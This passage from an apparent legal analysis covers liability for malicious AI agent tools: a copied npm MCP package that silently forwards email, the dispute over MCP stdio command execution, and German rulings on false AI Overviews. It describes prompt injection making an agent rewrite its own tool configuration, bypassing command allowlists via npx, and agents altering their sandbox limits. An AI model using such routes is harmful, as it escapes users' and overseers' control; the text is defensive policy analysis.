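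Somebody would have to notice the theft before they could report it. A film studio can search for its films online, but a business whose agent sent a normal-looking email had little reason to suspect anything. Koi published its report eight days after the malicious version was released. If npm had no duty to act before receiving a notice, it would owe nothing for the emails stolen in those eight days, even if a simple check would have found the extra line of code.

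Removal would then protect only people who had not yet installed the package. Even if npm had met a 48-hour deadline by acting within a minute of the notice, the installed copies would still have sent the thief thousands of emails a day, by Koi's estimate. When a service removes a pirated film, people can no longer watch it there, but a tool installed on someone's own computer keeps working without the registry.

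Under a copyright-style procedure, the developer could have filed a counter-notice stating under penalty of perjury that Koi was mistaken, and npm would have had to restore the package unless Koi sued. A copyright owner may well sue to defend its own rights, but Koi had lost no emails and might have had no claim. An attacker using a false name would also have little fear of being prosecuted for perjury. A procedure for malicious tools should therefore keep the tool offline during a dispute and have someone examine the code, which is usually easier than deciding whether a use of a copyrighted song is fair.

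A repeat-offender rule would also be too lenient. Copyright law tolerates a first offence because an ordinary user can misunderstand what is allowed, but a developer who adds a hidden recipient to every customer's email has not misunderstood the rules. One clear case of theft is enough reason to suspend the account and inspect its other packages. The developer of postmark-mcp had 31 others on npm, according to The Hacker News.

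Checking a tool once is not enough either. A reviewer who approved version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp would have been right to do so. Some tools can change without a new version. Unit 42 describes a ClawHub skill called money-radar that offered financial advice and fetched its list of recommended products from the publisher's website each time. The publisher earned commission from the links and could change them at any time without changing the skill on ClawHub.

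### When the notice is false

A fast procedure also makes it easier to attack honest developers. A competitor could report a popular tool as malware and take its users while it was offline. Copyright law penalizes false takedown notices, but the victim must prove that the sender knew the statement was false. The Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal, can award up to $30,000, according to its *I Want to File a Misrepresentation Claim*. That might not be enough for a developer who lost a large customer.

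ClawHub has used a rule that automatically hides a skill once more than three users have reported it, so four accounts could hide a rival's skill until a moderator restored it. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* says that abusing the reporting system can lead to action against an account, and that staff can lift a hold if the finding was wrong. These rules are sensible, but a faster appeal would help an honest developer more than later punishing whoever filed the false reports.

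A registry could also require evidence that someone can check. Koi could point to a line in a particular version, and anyone able to read code could confirm what it did. A complaint that merely calls a tool dangerous should lead to a review, and perhaps a temporary warning, before the registry removes anything.

### What the registries do now

The official MCP Registry opened in preview on 8 September 2025, a week before the first upload of postmark-mcp, and was still in preview in mid-2026. It stores descriptions of tools and their locations, while npm and similar registries store the code. Model Context Protocol (2025) promised that maintainers would remove malicious entries that users flagged.

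| Registry | Before a tool appears | After a report | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Checks that the publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the tool's name, but does not scan code | Maintainers can remove malware by hand | Marks the entry "deleted" but usually leaves it readable. Other catalogues decide whether to drop it |
| npm | Lets anyone with an account publish, and does some security scanning | Accepts abuse reports | Prevents new downloads |
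| ClawHub | Scans each new version and gives it a verdict | Staff can hide the listing, block downloads and ban the account | Prevents new downloads |

Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation" and says that the project relies largely on npm and other package registries for further moderation. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says that anyone who finds a malicious tool should report it to both the MCP Registry and the package registry. The policy is clear about the project's limited resources, but it gives the MCP Registry's users little protection when npm misses something, as it did with postmark-mcp.

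npm's owner, GitHub, announced stronger account security after other attacks in September 2025, including two-factor authentication and changes to publishing tokens. As Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) points out, these changes do not stop people from trusting an unofficial package. They make it harder to steal a developer's account, which would have helped Cline, but the developer of postmark-mcp apparently used his own.

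ClawHub claims the widest powers. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* lets staff ban severe offenders and does not promise a warning first in obvious cases. Copyright complaints go through a separate form, and staff review them by hand, according to OpenClaw's *Content Rights Requests*. ClawHub's stated powers cover listings, downloads and accounts, but not disabling a skill that someone has already installed.

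### Names, scans, pins and recalls

The MCP Registry's check on names would help against impersonation. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that only the owner of a domain or GitHub account can publish under it, so a stranger could not have listed the copied tool under Postmark's domain. He could still have listed it under his own account, and a hurried user might not have noticed the difference. Verified identity also gives a victim someone to sue, but it doesn't show that the person is honest, and the developer of postmark-mcp seems to have used his real name.

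Scanning before publication catches some malicious tools but also produces many doubtful warnings. In June 2026 OpenClaw published results for 67,453 skills. Three scanners had checked each skill, and an AI model then weighed their findings. The model judged 206 skills malicious and 25,504, more than a third of the catalogue, suspicious. Users who see warnings that often will probably learn to ignore them. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills, while a newer NVIDIA scanner designed for the risks of agents had flagged only 14. All three scanners flagged the same skill in only 468 cases, fewer than 1% of the catalogue. These figures cannot show how many malicious skills the system missed, because a skill counted as malicious only if the model judged it to be.

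A scan that compares each version with the previous one may be more useful. Version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp differed by a single line, which sent email to a fixed outside address. Koi's automated system detected it, so a large registry would struggle to argue that such a check was impossible. Running one on every package would cost more, and developers sometimes have a good reason to add a recipient, such as keeping an archive.

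Pinning would have protected anyone who had approved an earlier version and stayed with it, but not someone who first installed the package after 17 September, because they would have pinned the malicious version. A rule rejecting versions less than two days old would have blocked the rogue Cline release, but it would have let version 1.0.16 through six days before Koi's report. Pinning also delays security fixes, and it cannot freeze the code of a tool that runs on its provider's servers, though the orchestrator can still check whether the tool's description has changed.

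Notice-and-takedown lacks a way to recall tools that people have already downloaded. A carmaker can write to the owners of a faulty model because someone keeps a register of them, but a package registry generally has no record of who is still using a download. An orchestrator can identify each tool it is about to start, so if registries published a list of malicious versions, it could check the list before each start, suspend any tool on it and show the user the reason.

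Much of what notice-and-takedown requires already exists. The MCP Registry marks removed entries as deleted, and other catalogues can copy that status, although Model Context Protocol says only that they "may prefer" to drop such tools. OSV published its machine-readable record of postmark-mcp on 26 September, the day after Koi's report. An orchestrator that checked this record could have stopped the remaining thefts that day with very little effort.

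A recall list would be a target for attackers, because a false entry could disable a legitimate tool at thousands of businesses at once. Requiring two people to confirm each entry would reduce that risk, and so would letting users override a suspension after reading the reason for it. A recall also can't retrieve stolen emails or undo everything a tool has done. Unit 42 found that some early ClawHub skills set up scheduled jobs that kept running after the user removed the skill. Users would still need a clear warning to clean their computers and change their passwords.

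The law could reasonably require a registry to act quickly on a specific, checkable report and to publish the removal in a form that software can read. The orchestrator's company should then have to stop running the tool, and to ask again when a description changes. Neither duty would require anyone to predict which strangers will turn out to be thieves. The law would need more care with scans, because if every "suspicious" label counted as knowledge of a malicious tool, ClawHub would have had guilty knowledge of 25,504 skills, and OpenClaw would have been safer not scanning at all. Prodigy faced the same problem when it screened its forum. A safe harbour should therefore protect registries that scan, unless they ignore clear evidence about a particular tool.

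## The dispute over MCP's command execution, and who can prevent harm most cheaply

Registries have to deal with malicious tools one at a time. In April 2026 the security company OX Security argued in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* that Anthropic could protect everyone at once by changing MCP itself. The paper concerns MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code that programmers use to build tools and orchestrators. Anthropic declined to make the change. The two companies largely agree on what the code does but disagree about who should make it safe. Lawyers and economists have a well-developed way of approaching that question.

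### How a setting becomes a command

When a tool runs on the user's own computer, the orchestrator usually connects to it through stdio (standard input and output). The orchestrator starts the tool as a separate program, and the two exchange text directly. The command that starts the tool comes from a configuration file. An ordinary entry might name the program "python" and the file "myapp.py".

The SDK passes this command to the operating system without checking that it will start an MCP tool. Cantina, another security company, reproduces the lines of one SDK that pass on whatever program name and arguments the configuration contains. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* gives the example of a configuration entry that deletes every file on the machine. The SDK would return an error because no tool had answered, but only after the command had run.

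This does no harm as long as only the computer's owner can write the configuration, so OX looked for products that let a stranger write it. LangFlow, an IBM-owned program for building AI workflows, gave a session token to anyone who asked, and anyone with the token could add a "tool" with any command. OX found more than 915 copies of LangFlow on the public internet. LettaAI's settings page offered only remote tools, but its server accepted stdio entries. The researchers altered a request on its way to the server and ran commands on LettaAI's production machines.

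Flowise, another program of this kind, accepted only certain commands to prevent the problem. One of them was npx, which downloads and runs packages and has an option for running any other command. OX used that option to get past the restriction in one step.

The attack on Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, used prompt injection. A hidden instruction from a website made the agent add an entry to its own MCP configuration, and the new command ran without the user's approval. OX calls this a "zero-click" attack, although its account begins with the victim copying a prompt from the attacker's site. Cursor, Claude Code and Gemini CLI required at least one click, but a user could click without knowing what the change would do.

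### How solid the figures are

OX's headline figures are 150 million downloads, 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that the researchers counted the 7,000 and extrapolated the 200,000 from them. It describes the 7,000 as servers on public addresses with stdio active, but a stranger cannot necessarily choose the command that each one runs. The download figure measures MCP's popularity and is a poor measure of how many people are in danger. By July the SDKs had passed 400 million downloads a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

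The case studies are better evidence. OX Security ran commands on six live platforms, and its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists 12 CVEs, entries in a public catalogue of software flaws. All 12 are in products built on MCP rather than in the SDKs. It also lists five that other researchers had found separately. One of those five was in MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own testing program, so even people close to the standard had made the mistake.

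OX also sells protection against the flaw. When it announced the flaw, it told customers that its products now detect risky stdio configurations. This gives the company a reason to describe the problem as dramatically as possible, but it does not cast doubt on the working attacks.

### What Anthropic said, and what OX says it said

According to VentureBeat, the only word Anthropic put on the record was "expected". By OX's summary, Anthropic also called the design a secure default and said that checking inputs was the developer's responsibility. Anthropic published no separate statement and did not answer VentureBeat's questions. Nine days after OX first contacted it in January, Anthropic added a note to its security policy advising caution with stdio. The researchers said, "This change didn't fix anything," and it is true that the note did not fix the code.

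The MCP project defends the design more fully in its security policy. (Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation in December 2025 but still maintains the SDKs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*.) The policy says that a malicious local tool can already run any code once the user has started it. It adds that stdio "is not a sandbox" and that anyone who wants to restrict a tool must enforce the restriction themselves. On this view, a person who can write the configuration already has permission to run commands on the machine.

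That reasoning works well for a programmer's own laptop, but badly for a website whose settings page is open to strangers or an agent that can edit its own configuration after reading a web page. With LangFlow, LettaAI and Windsurf, companies other than Anthropic let outsiders reach the configuration. But Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, and a prompt injection could change its configuration too, once the user had clicked to allow the edit.

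The security blog flyingpenguin quotes similar answers that other companies gave OX in its *Ox Security Report*. Like Anthropic, LangChain pointed to developers, saying that application authors must check untrusted input. LangChain's widely used software sits between the SDK and the finished product. FastMCP, which makes a similar layer, pointed instead to the standard, saying that stdio starts a program by design, "per the MCP specification".

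### "So is git clone"

Hirschberg (2026), in *If "stdio" is a Vulnerability, So Is "git clone"*, accepts that the downstream bugs are real but denies that MCP is unusual. He is chief technology officer of ARMO, which also sells security products. He points out that programmers' tools have long run commands that they find in files. An npm package can run a command when someone installs it, which is how the rogue Cline release installed OpenClaw. Jupyter, a program popular with data scientists, has used a configuration file much like MCP's since about 2015. One kind of settings file in the VS Code editor can run a command without approval as soon as the user opens a folder. He ranks MCP in the middle, because apps such as Cursor ask the user to approve each new tool.

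His best example is Git, which programmers use to track changes to code. Git runs scripts from a special folder, and nobody considers that a flaw. In 2024, however, researchers found that a malicious project could write its own script into that folder while someone was copying the project. That was a flaw because a stranger's input had reached a folder meant only for the owner's. If the same test applies to MCP, the fault lies mainly with products like LangFlow that let a stranger's input through.

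But common practice is only a partial defence in law. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two American tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Carter Rees, an AI executive, made a related point about MCP to VentureBeat, arguing that when so many independent teams make the same mistake, it is no longer just a developer's mistake.

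Hirschberg concedes that agents have changed the situation. Older designs relied on a person reading the file before anything ran, but an agent can now write the file itself after a prompt injection. He recommends copying direnv, which stores a hash of each approved file and requires approval again after any edit. Invariant Labs proposed the same kind of pinning for tool descriptions. This check would probably have stopped the Windsurf attack, as long as the approval box showed the whole command.

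### What has changed since

The MCP project had addressed part of the problem before OX began its research. Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, proposed requiring orchestrators with one-click installation to get the user's consent before running a command, and the project adopted the proposal. MCP's current guidance requires them to show the exact command in full, but only recommends running the tool in a sandbox. On an open website, the attacker is the person clicking "approve", so a consent box also gives no protection there.

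VentureBeat found that the protocol itself had not changed by 1 May. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes the new version released on 28 July as the largest revision since launch. The announcement includes tighter rules on logging in to remote tools, but it mentions no change to how stdio starts a local program. The project's security group lists isolating stdio programs among the topics it shares with another group, so a change may still come.

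The US National Security Agency took a position between the two companies. Its *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) says MCP was released with a "flexible and underspecified design". The document calls for more careful implementation, which would be downstream work, and clearer specifications, which would be upstream work.

### The cheapest way to avoid an accident

American judges have a rough formula for deciding whether someone should have taken a precaution. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Failing to take the precaution is careless if B is less than P × L. Since few precautions are perfect, B should be compared with only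 the part of the expected loss that the precaution would prevent.

The formula judges one party at a time, but the legal scholar Guido Calabresi was more interested in choosing between parties. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that the law should generally place a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to compare the cost of prevention with the cost of the accident. The economist Steven Shavell studied accidents that both sides can help to prevent. If the injurer always pays in full, the victim has little financial reason to be careful, so a good rule has to give both sides such a reason.

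Suppose 1,000 businesses use software built on the same SDK, and each has a 2% chance per year of an attack that costs $100,000. The expected annual loss is $2,000 per business, or $2 million in all. The SDK's maker could spend $300,000 on an upstream fix that stops 80% of attacks, or each business could buy a local check that stops 60%. The check costs $1,000 in one version of the example and $100 in the other.

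| Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2 million | $2 million |
| Local checks at $1,000 | $1 million | $0.8 million | $1.8 million |
| Upstream fix | $0.3 million | $0.4 million | $0.7 million |
| Upstream fix and local checks at $1,000 | $1.3 million | $0.16 million | $1.46 million |
| Local checks at $100 | $0.1 million | $0.8 million | $0.9 million |
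| Upstream fix and local checks at $100 | $0.4 million | $0.16 million | $0.56 million |

If the check costs $1,000, the SDK's maker is clearly the cheapest avoider and should act alone. But a court that looked at one business in isolation could find it at fault for skipping the check. Without the upstream fix, the check prevents $1,200 of expected loss, so skipping it is careless under the Hand formula. With the fix, the check prevents only $240, so it is worth buying only because the SDK's maker did nothing.

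If the businesses had to bear every loss, each would buy the $1,000 check, and the total would be $1.8 million. They would do better to pay $300 each towards the upstream fix, which would save each of them $1,600. But a thousand strangers would have to organise this, and each would be tempted to let the others pay. People who download a free SDK are unlikely to have negotiated with its maker.

If the check costs $100, the best result is for everyone to act. But if the SDK's maker had to pay for every loss, the businesses would have no reason to spend the $100. A better rule would make the maker liable if it omits the fix and leave the businesses with the losses that remain. If those losses fall on outsiders, such as customers whose data leaks, the businesses would have to be liable to them. Under this form of shared liability, each party is responsible for the precaution it failed to take,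 and losses need not always be divided by percentage.

### Whether MCP resembles the example

The changes OX proposed would probably succeed less than 80% of the time. One was to let developers set a list of permitted commands in advance, which would have stopped a stranger from running arbitrary commands through LangFlow or LettaAI. It would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because an attacker who writes a tool can put harmful code in the tool itself and leave the starting command looking normal. OX's successful attack on Flowise also shows that a list of program names is weak if it includes npx. The list would need to specify the arguments too, which would make it less convenient.

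OX also suggested a setting with "unsafe" in its name that developers would have to switch on before the SDK ran arbitrary commands. This would take little effort and would warn developers who had not realised that a form on a website could run commands. It would not block a determined attacker, and some developers would copy the setting from a sample without thinking, as many did with Anthropic's GitHub agent. But Anthropic's reasons for keeping stdio flexible do not seem to justify refusing it.

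The $300,000 also leaves out the fix's cost to everyone else. A strict list could break working setups, which their owners would have to rewrite. In the version with $100 checks, adding the upstream fix prevents another $640,000 of losses, so the fix isn't worthwhile if those repairs cost more than $340 per business. Repairs could plausibly cost more than that, because the standard is used to start every kind of local program.

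The example also has only two levels, but the real chain has others in between, such as LangFlow's maintainers. They could protect every copy that receives their update, and unlike Anthropic, they know whether strangers can reach the settings page. They therefore seem able to prevent harm from that flaw most easily. OX reported the flaw to them on 11 January and says they did not acknowledge it directly until 18 March. The makers of LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT had released fixes by May.

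Finally, the figure of $0.56 million assumes that the two defences fail independently, so that the local check stops 60% of the attacks that get past the upstream fix. If the check caught only attacks that the fix already stops, the total would be $0.8 million, and the businesses would have wasted their $100. This could easily happen if both defences filter for the same suspicious phrases.

### Injection rates and permissions

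The 2% is hard to estimate for prompt injection. Developers and independent testers measure how often a model obeys an attack, but the yearly risk also depends on how many attacks arrive and what the agent can do afterwards. Suppose a model obeys one injected instruction in 100. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If better training halved the model's rate, the chance would still be about 39%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures, as OpenAI's automated attacker did.

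If the orchestrator's limits block 49 of every 50 harmful actions the model attempts, the chance of at least one loss falls to about 2%, although the model is as easy to fool as before. Limits can also make each loss smaller. A sandbox that reduced the cost of an attack from $100,000 to $20,000 would cut the expected loss in the example to $0.4 million, the same result as the upstream fix, even if it detected no injections.

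Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to the software security organisation OWASP, recommended such limits at a conference in June but warned that they can fail too. In some attacks, a list of approved commands helped the attacker because the agent already had permission to run everything the attack needed. In others, the agent's own output changed the boundaries of its sandbox. An orchestrator should therefore keep its limits, including the MCP configuration, where the agent cannot edit them.

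Simon Willison has described a "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Under Meta's "rule of two", an agent should have at most two of these in a session unless a person approves its actions. Fogel considers this helpful but incomplete, because some attacks have worked with only two.

The letting agency's agent had all three, since it could read the manager's mailbox, open a stranger's web page and send email. The manager wanted the summary by email, so removing email access would have made the task impossible. But the orchestrator could have let the agent email only the manager's address for that task. This would have taken almost no effort and would have stopped the agent from emailing the mailbox's contents to an outside address.

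### Must the orchestrator reject a tool's lies?

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, places most of the responsibility downstream. He argues from Promise Theory, a way of analysing systems whose parts make their own decisions. No part can make a promise on another's behalf, so whoever receives something is responsible for choosing to accept it. The model only recommends an action, and the orchestrator, which Burgess calls the agent "wrapper", decides whether to carry it out. If a tool misreports its results, the wrapper has to reject them. The user has the final responsibility for choosing to use the system, although Burgess allows that negligence elsewhere could shift the blame.

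He is right that an orchestrator has a choice that a telephone company lacks. But being last in the chain doesn't mean it can tell that something is wrong. The copied Postmark tool correctly reported that it had sent the email, so the orchestrator had nothing to reject, and it could not easily have checked the claim about the builder either. Making the orchestrator pay for such losses would still encourage it to choose its tools more carefully, but would work mostly as insurance.

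A purely downstream rule can also be wasteful. In the first version of the example, it leads to a thousand local checks and costs $1.8 million in total, when the SDK's maker could have reduced the total to $0.7 million.

| Layer | What it can prevent fairly cheaply | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| SDK maintainers | Developers exposing commands to strangers without realising it | Malicious tools that start normally |
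| Tool providers and registries | Known malicious versions, impersonation of verified names | New attacks, and harm from copies already installed |
| Model developer | Many simple injections, through training | Persistent or unfamiliar attacks |
| Orchestrator | Unapproved changes to settings, and actions outside the task | False statements, and theft inside a tool's own code |
| Deployer | Large losses, by giving the agent little access | Flaws in software it cannot inspect |
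| User | Obviously wrong actions, if the approval box is clear | Anything the box hides or the user has no time to check |

No row in the table covers every attack, so no single company could comply with a rule that required it to stop them all. But a company cannot excuse the lack of a precaution by saying it would have been imperfect. The upstream fix in the example lets through one attack in five and is still well worth its cost. A court applying the Hand formula would identify the missing precaution and ask how much it would have cost. The missing precaution might be a login requirement on one settings page for LangFlow, or a warning in the code itself for Anthropic. Either company would find it difficult to argue that its precaution was too expensive, although a claim against Anthropic would also depend on whether the law holds the maker of a free component liable for the finished product.

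## Google's AI Overviews in the German courts

Login requirements and lists of permitted commands don't protect people from false accusations of fraud in AI summaries. German courts have begun to decide who is responsible for such summaries, mostly in cases about AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google puts above its ordinary search results. On 28 May 2026, a court in Munich held Google directly responsible for false claims in two AI Overviews. Four days later, a court in Berlin described the feature as merely a new format for search results. The disagreement matters to anyone who runs an agent, because an agent's summary of a web page is much like an AI Overview.

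### The EU's safe harbours

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU regulation on online intermediaries, contains three safe harbours. Article 4 protects a mere conduit, such as an internet access provider, from liability for what it transmits, provided it does not start the transmission, choose the receiver, or choose or change the information. Article 5 protects caching, in which a network keeps temporary copies only to make later transmission more efficient or secure. Article 6 protects a host, which stores information at the request of the user who provided it. A host loses this protection if it learns of illegal content and does not remove it quickly. In a claim for damages, being aware of facts that make the illegality apparent also counts as learning of it.

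| Condition | Does an orchestrator meet it? |
|---|---|
| Conduit: does not start the transmission | Doubtful. The user sets the task, but the agent decides which pages to request and when |
| Conduit: does not select the receiver | Usually, when the agent answers its own user. Not when it chooses whom to email |
| Conduit: does not select or modify the information | Not if the agent picks out passages or rewrites them |
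| Cache: keeps unmodified copies only to help transmission | Perhaps for a saved copy of a page, but not for a summary of it |
| Host: stores what a user provided, at that user's request | Yes for files the user uploads. Not for text the model has written |
| Host: has no knowledge, or removes the content quickly | Often, until someone complains |

A company must meet all of Article 4's conditions to count as a mere conduit, so one that rewrites what it passes on does not qualify, however little it knows about the content. Article 6 is a poor fit too, because the summary is not the website owner's text and the owner never asked anyone to store it. That remains true even if the owner is also a user of the company's service, as the company might argue, since many owners want search tools to find them.

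A company that falls outside the safe harbours loses a defence, but whether it is liable still depends on national law. Even when a safe harbour applies, courts can order a company to stop an infringement, as the Munich court noted in LG München I (2026), where the claimants sought such an order and not damages. The safe harbours also don't cover every claim. In its *Russmedia* judgment, the EU's highest court did not let an online marketplace use the hosting defence against a data-protection claim.

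### "Yes", said the summary

The claimants were a Munich publishing house with 12 brands and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. The publishing house sells through an online shop called Verlagshaus24. When someone typed that name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"). On 20 January 2026, a search for the two terms together produced an AI Overview that began with "yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. A search six days later produced a different text that also began with "yes".

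Together, the two overviews accused the publishers of luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, changing names to avoid detection, and demanding money from people who had already paid. One claimed that the shop billed customers for "premium gold packages" after telephone calls that never took place. Both overviews linked the publishers to unrelated companies and cited a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

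The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, the overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company, so the system was evidently able to tell them apart.

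The court banned most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google argued that the order was unnecessary because the old texts no longer appeared. The court disagreed because the system might generate the same claims again and Google had not given a binding promise to pay a penalty if that happened. Such an order covers later repeats of a claim, which notice-and-takedown handles badly.

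### Three reasons for treating the words as Google's

Under German law, a court can order an "interferer" to stop violating someone's rights, even if the interferer is not at fault. A direct interferer causes the violation, while an indirect one contributes to it. According to Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, courts have long treated search engines as indirect interferers, liable only after someone tells them of a manifest infringement.

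A search engine becomes a direct interferer if it makes other people's content its own. The test is whether a reasonable average user would think that the company had visibly taken responsibility for the content. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, has told judges to be cautious about finding that a company has made content its own. The Munich court found that Google had done so, for three main reasons.

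The court first considered the form of the text. Unlike a list of links, these overviews answered the searcher's question. They opened by agreeing with the searcher's suspicion, then sorted the accusations under headings and finished with advice on what the reader should do. None of the linked pages had this arrangement. The court attributed the result to Google because Google had chosen to offer the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

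The court gave most weight to the second reason, that some of the claims appeared in none of the search results. No linked page connected the publishers with the other companies, so on this point Google could not have been passing on anyone else's words.

The third was that the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue, because they could not take action against the linked websites for claims those websites had never made. If Google only had to respond to obvious violations, a victim whose case needed careful examination would have no remedy.

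### Why the older search rulings did not help Google

Google relied on two rulings of the Federal Court of Justice. In the first, from 2018, the court refused to make search engines check pages before listing them. It reasoned that people cannot use the internet sensibly without search engines, and that a general duty to check could threaten the search engines' existence. A search engine also has no relationship with the people who write the pages, so it usually can't investigate whether what they wrote is true. It therefore has to act only when someone points out a violation that is obvious at first glance.

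The Munich court accepted all this for links but not for AI Overviews. Ordinary results already make the mass of information usable, so people can manage without a summary. Google could also check a summary against its source pages without contacting anyone. Google argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it offered no evidence.

The second ruling, from 2013, concerned autocomplete and was less favourable to Google. The Federal Court held that a search engine is responsible in principle for suggestions that its own program puts together, though it normally had to act only once it knew of a possible violation. The Munich court thought that AI Overviews went well beyond autocomplete, because an overview gives the user an answer rather than suggesting a question. In the Munich case, Google's software supplied both the word "scam" and the answer "yes".

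Google also argued that users could follow the links, and that sensible people know not to trust AI blindly. But German press law has long protected people from false headlines, even when an article inside the newspaper corrects the headline, because many readers see only the front page. The court applied the same reasoning to the overviews, which were complete answers with no indication that they might be unreliable. It added that a summary would be far less useful if users had to check every link behind it.

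That last point is persuasive, because Google could hardly advertise the feature as a way to save time and then blame users for not spending the time. The general "AI overview" label did not help Google, but a prominent warning beside a particular accusation might have made some difference, since the court relied partly on the lack of one.

### What the publishers lost and what the court left open

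The court rejected some of the publishers' claims. One overview said that they worked with a particular debt collector. The court did not consider this damaging enough to require Google to prove it was true, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. The publishers also asked for a ban on the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, but neither overview contained it. The court would not prohibit a conclusion that readers might have drawn themselves. Google had to pay 80% of the court costs and the publishers 10% each.

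For seriously damaging factual claims, the burden of proof was reversed. Google had to show that they were true, but its only evidence was complaints on review sites and forums. The court held that reviews by unknown customers proved nothing, partly because review sites don't check them either. Any company whose agent repeats accusations from the web would have the same difficulty, because the page the agent relied on is often the company's only evidence.

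The court treated the overviews' general statement that the publishers were known for dubious practices as an opinion. German law protects even unreasonable opinions, but this one was based on the false connection with the other companies. The court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual, because an algorithm had produced the opinion and no person held it.

The most important open question is whether Google had to do anything before the publishers complained. The court said a check might be required only after notice, but it did not need to decide this because the publishers had given notice twice. It did rule that the duty is not limited to obvious violations. The judgment is therefore weaker authority than the phrase "directly liable" suggests. It establishes that Google may not ignore a specific complaint, but it doesn't settle whether Google is responsible for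 a false summary from the moment it appears.

In June, So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that Google had publicly disputed the decision. The decision was only an interim order, and the marketing news site PPC Land, which published a detailed account of the reasoning, noted that Google could still appeal.

### Berlin and the perfume copies

In the Berlin case, LG Berlin II (2026), the claimant belonged to a group that makes and sells branded perfumes. When users asked Google for "scent twins" of one of the group's perfumes, the AI features listed cheaper imitations and linked to their sellers. The claimant argued that this infringed its trademarks and was unfair competition. The court rejected both arguments on 1 June.

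A company infringes an EU trademark only if it itself uses the mark, which requires that it control the use and that the mark appear in its own commercial communication. The EU's Court of Justice had already held that Google does not use a trademark merely by letting advertisers choose it as a paid search keyword. The Berlin court took the same view of the summaries. It thought that a reasonably attentive user would understand, even without references to the sources, that the AI was condensing search results. Sponsored listings for the imitations, which sometimes appeared above the summary, made no difference.

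The unfair competition claim failed because a perfume seller and a search engine are not competitors. Google received no payment for the links in the summaries, and any help it gave to the makers of imitations was incidental.

The two rulings can partly be reconciled, although The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* presents them as contradictory. Someone can repeat a defamatory claim without using anyone's trademark, and the Berlin case did not depend on the AI inventing anything. The perfume claimant had also told the court explicitly that it was not complaining about a failure to act after notice, which was a large part of the publishers' complaint.

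But the different areas of law don't fully explain the conflicting rulings. Both courts asked whether Google had made the content its own and how an ordinary user would see it, and they gave opposite answers. They also disagreed about control. The Munich court held Google responsible because nobody else could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin court found that Google lacked decisive influence because the answer depended on what other people had published. Each court described half of the process, since Google designs the system that selects and rewrites the pages but doesn't write the pages themselves. The Munich view is better for a connection that the system made up, while the Berlin view is at least reasonable for a list of shops that really do sell imitation perfume.

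### Frankfurt, Aachen and the next appeal

A Frankfurt court had considered AI Overviews eight months earlier, on 10 September 2025. Plastic surgeons objected to a summary about penis enlargement, arguing under competition law that a dominant search engine was obstructing their business. According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit*, the court found the summary "ultimately not false" when read as a whole and dismissed the application, but accepted that an objectively wrong overview could be an unlawful obstruction. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* points out that this gives companies a way to challenge false AI texts under antitrust law, though it would be of little use against a small company whose agent makes the same mistake.

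The Frankfurt and Munich decisions suggest that a correction counts if it is in the summary itself, but not if the reader has to follow a link to find it. That would be a sensible rule for agents too.

The Munich reasoning has since been applied to AI Mode, a version of Google search in which users can ask follow-up questions. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes an order that a court in Aachen made on 24 September. A doctor who had recently left a university hospital learned from a colleague that AI Mode attributed a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment disputes to him, all of which concerned a different former professor. He wrote to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's warning in September did not help either.

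The Aachen court followed the Munich court in holding Google responsible for what its AI search generates. It also relied on the doctor's two complaints, and observed that if Google had submitted his objections to its own AI, it would have discovered that the claims were false. As in the Munich case, Google already knew about the problem, so the court did not have to decide what duties Google had before anyone complained.

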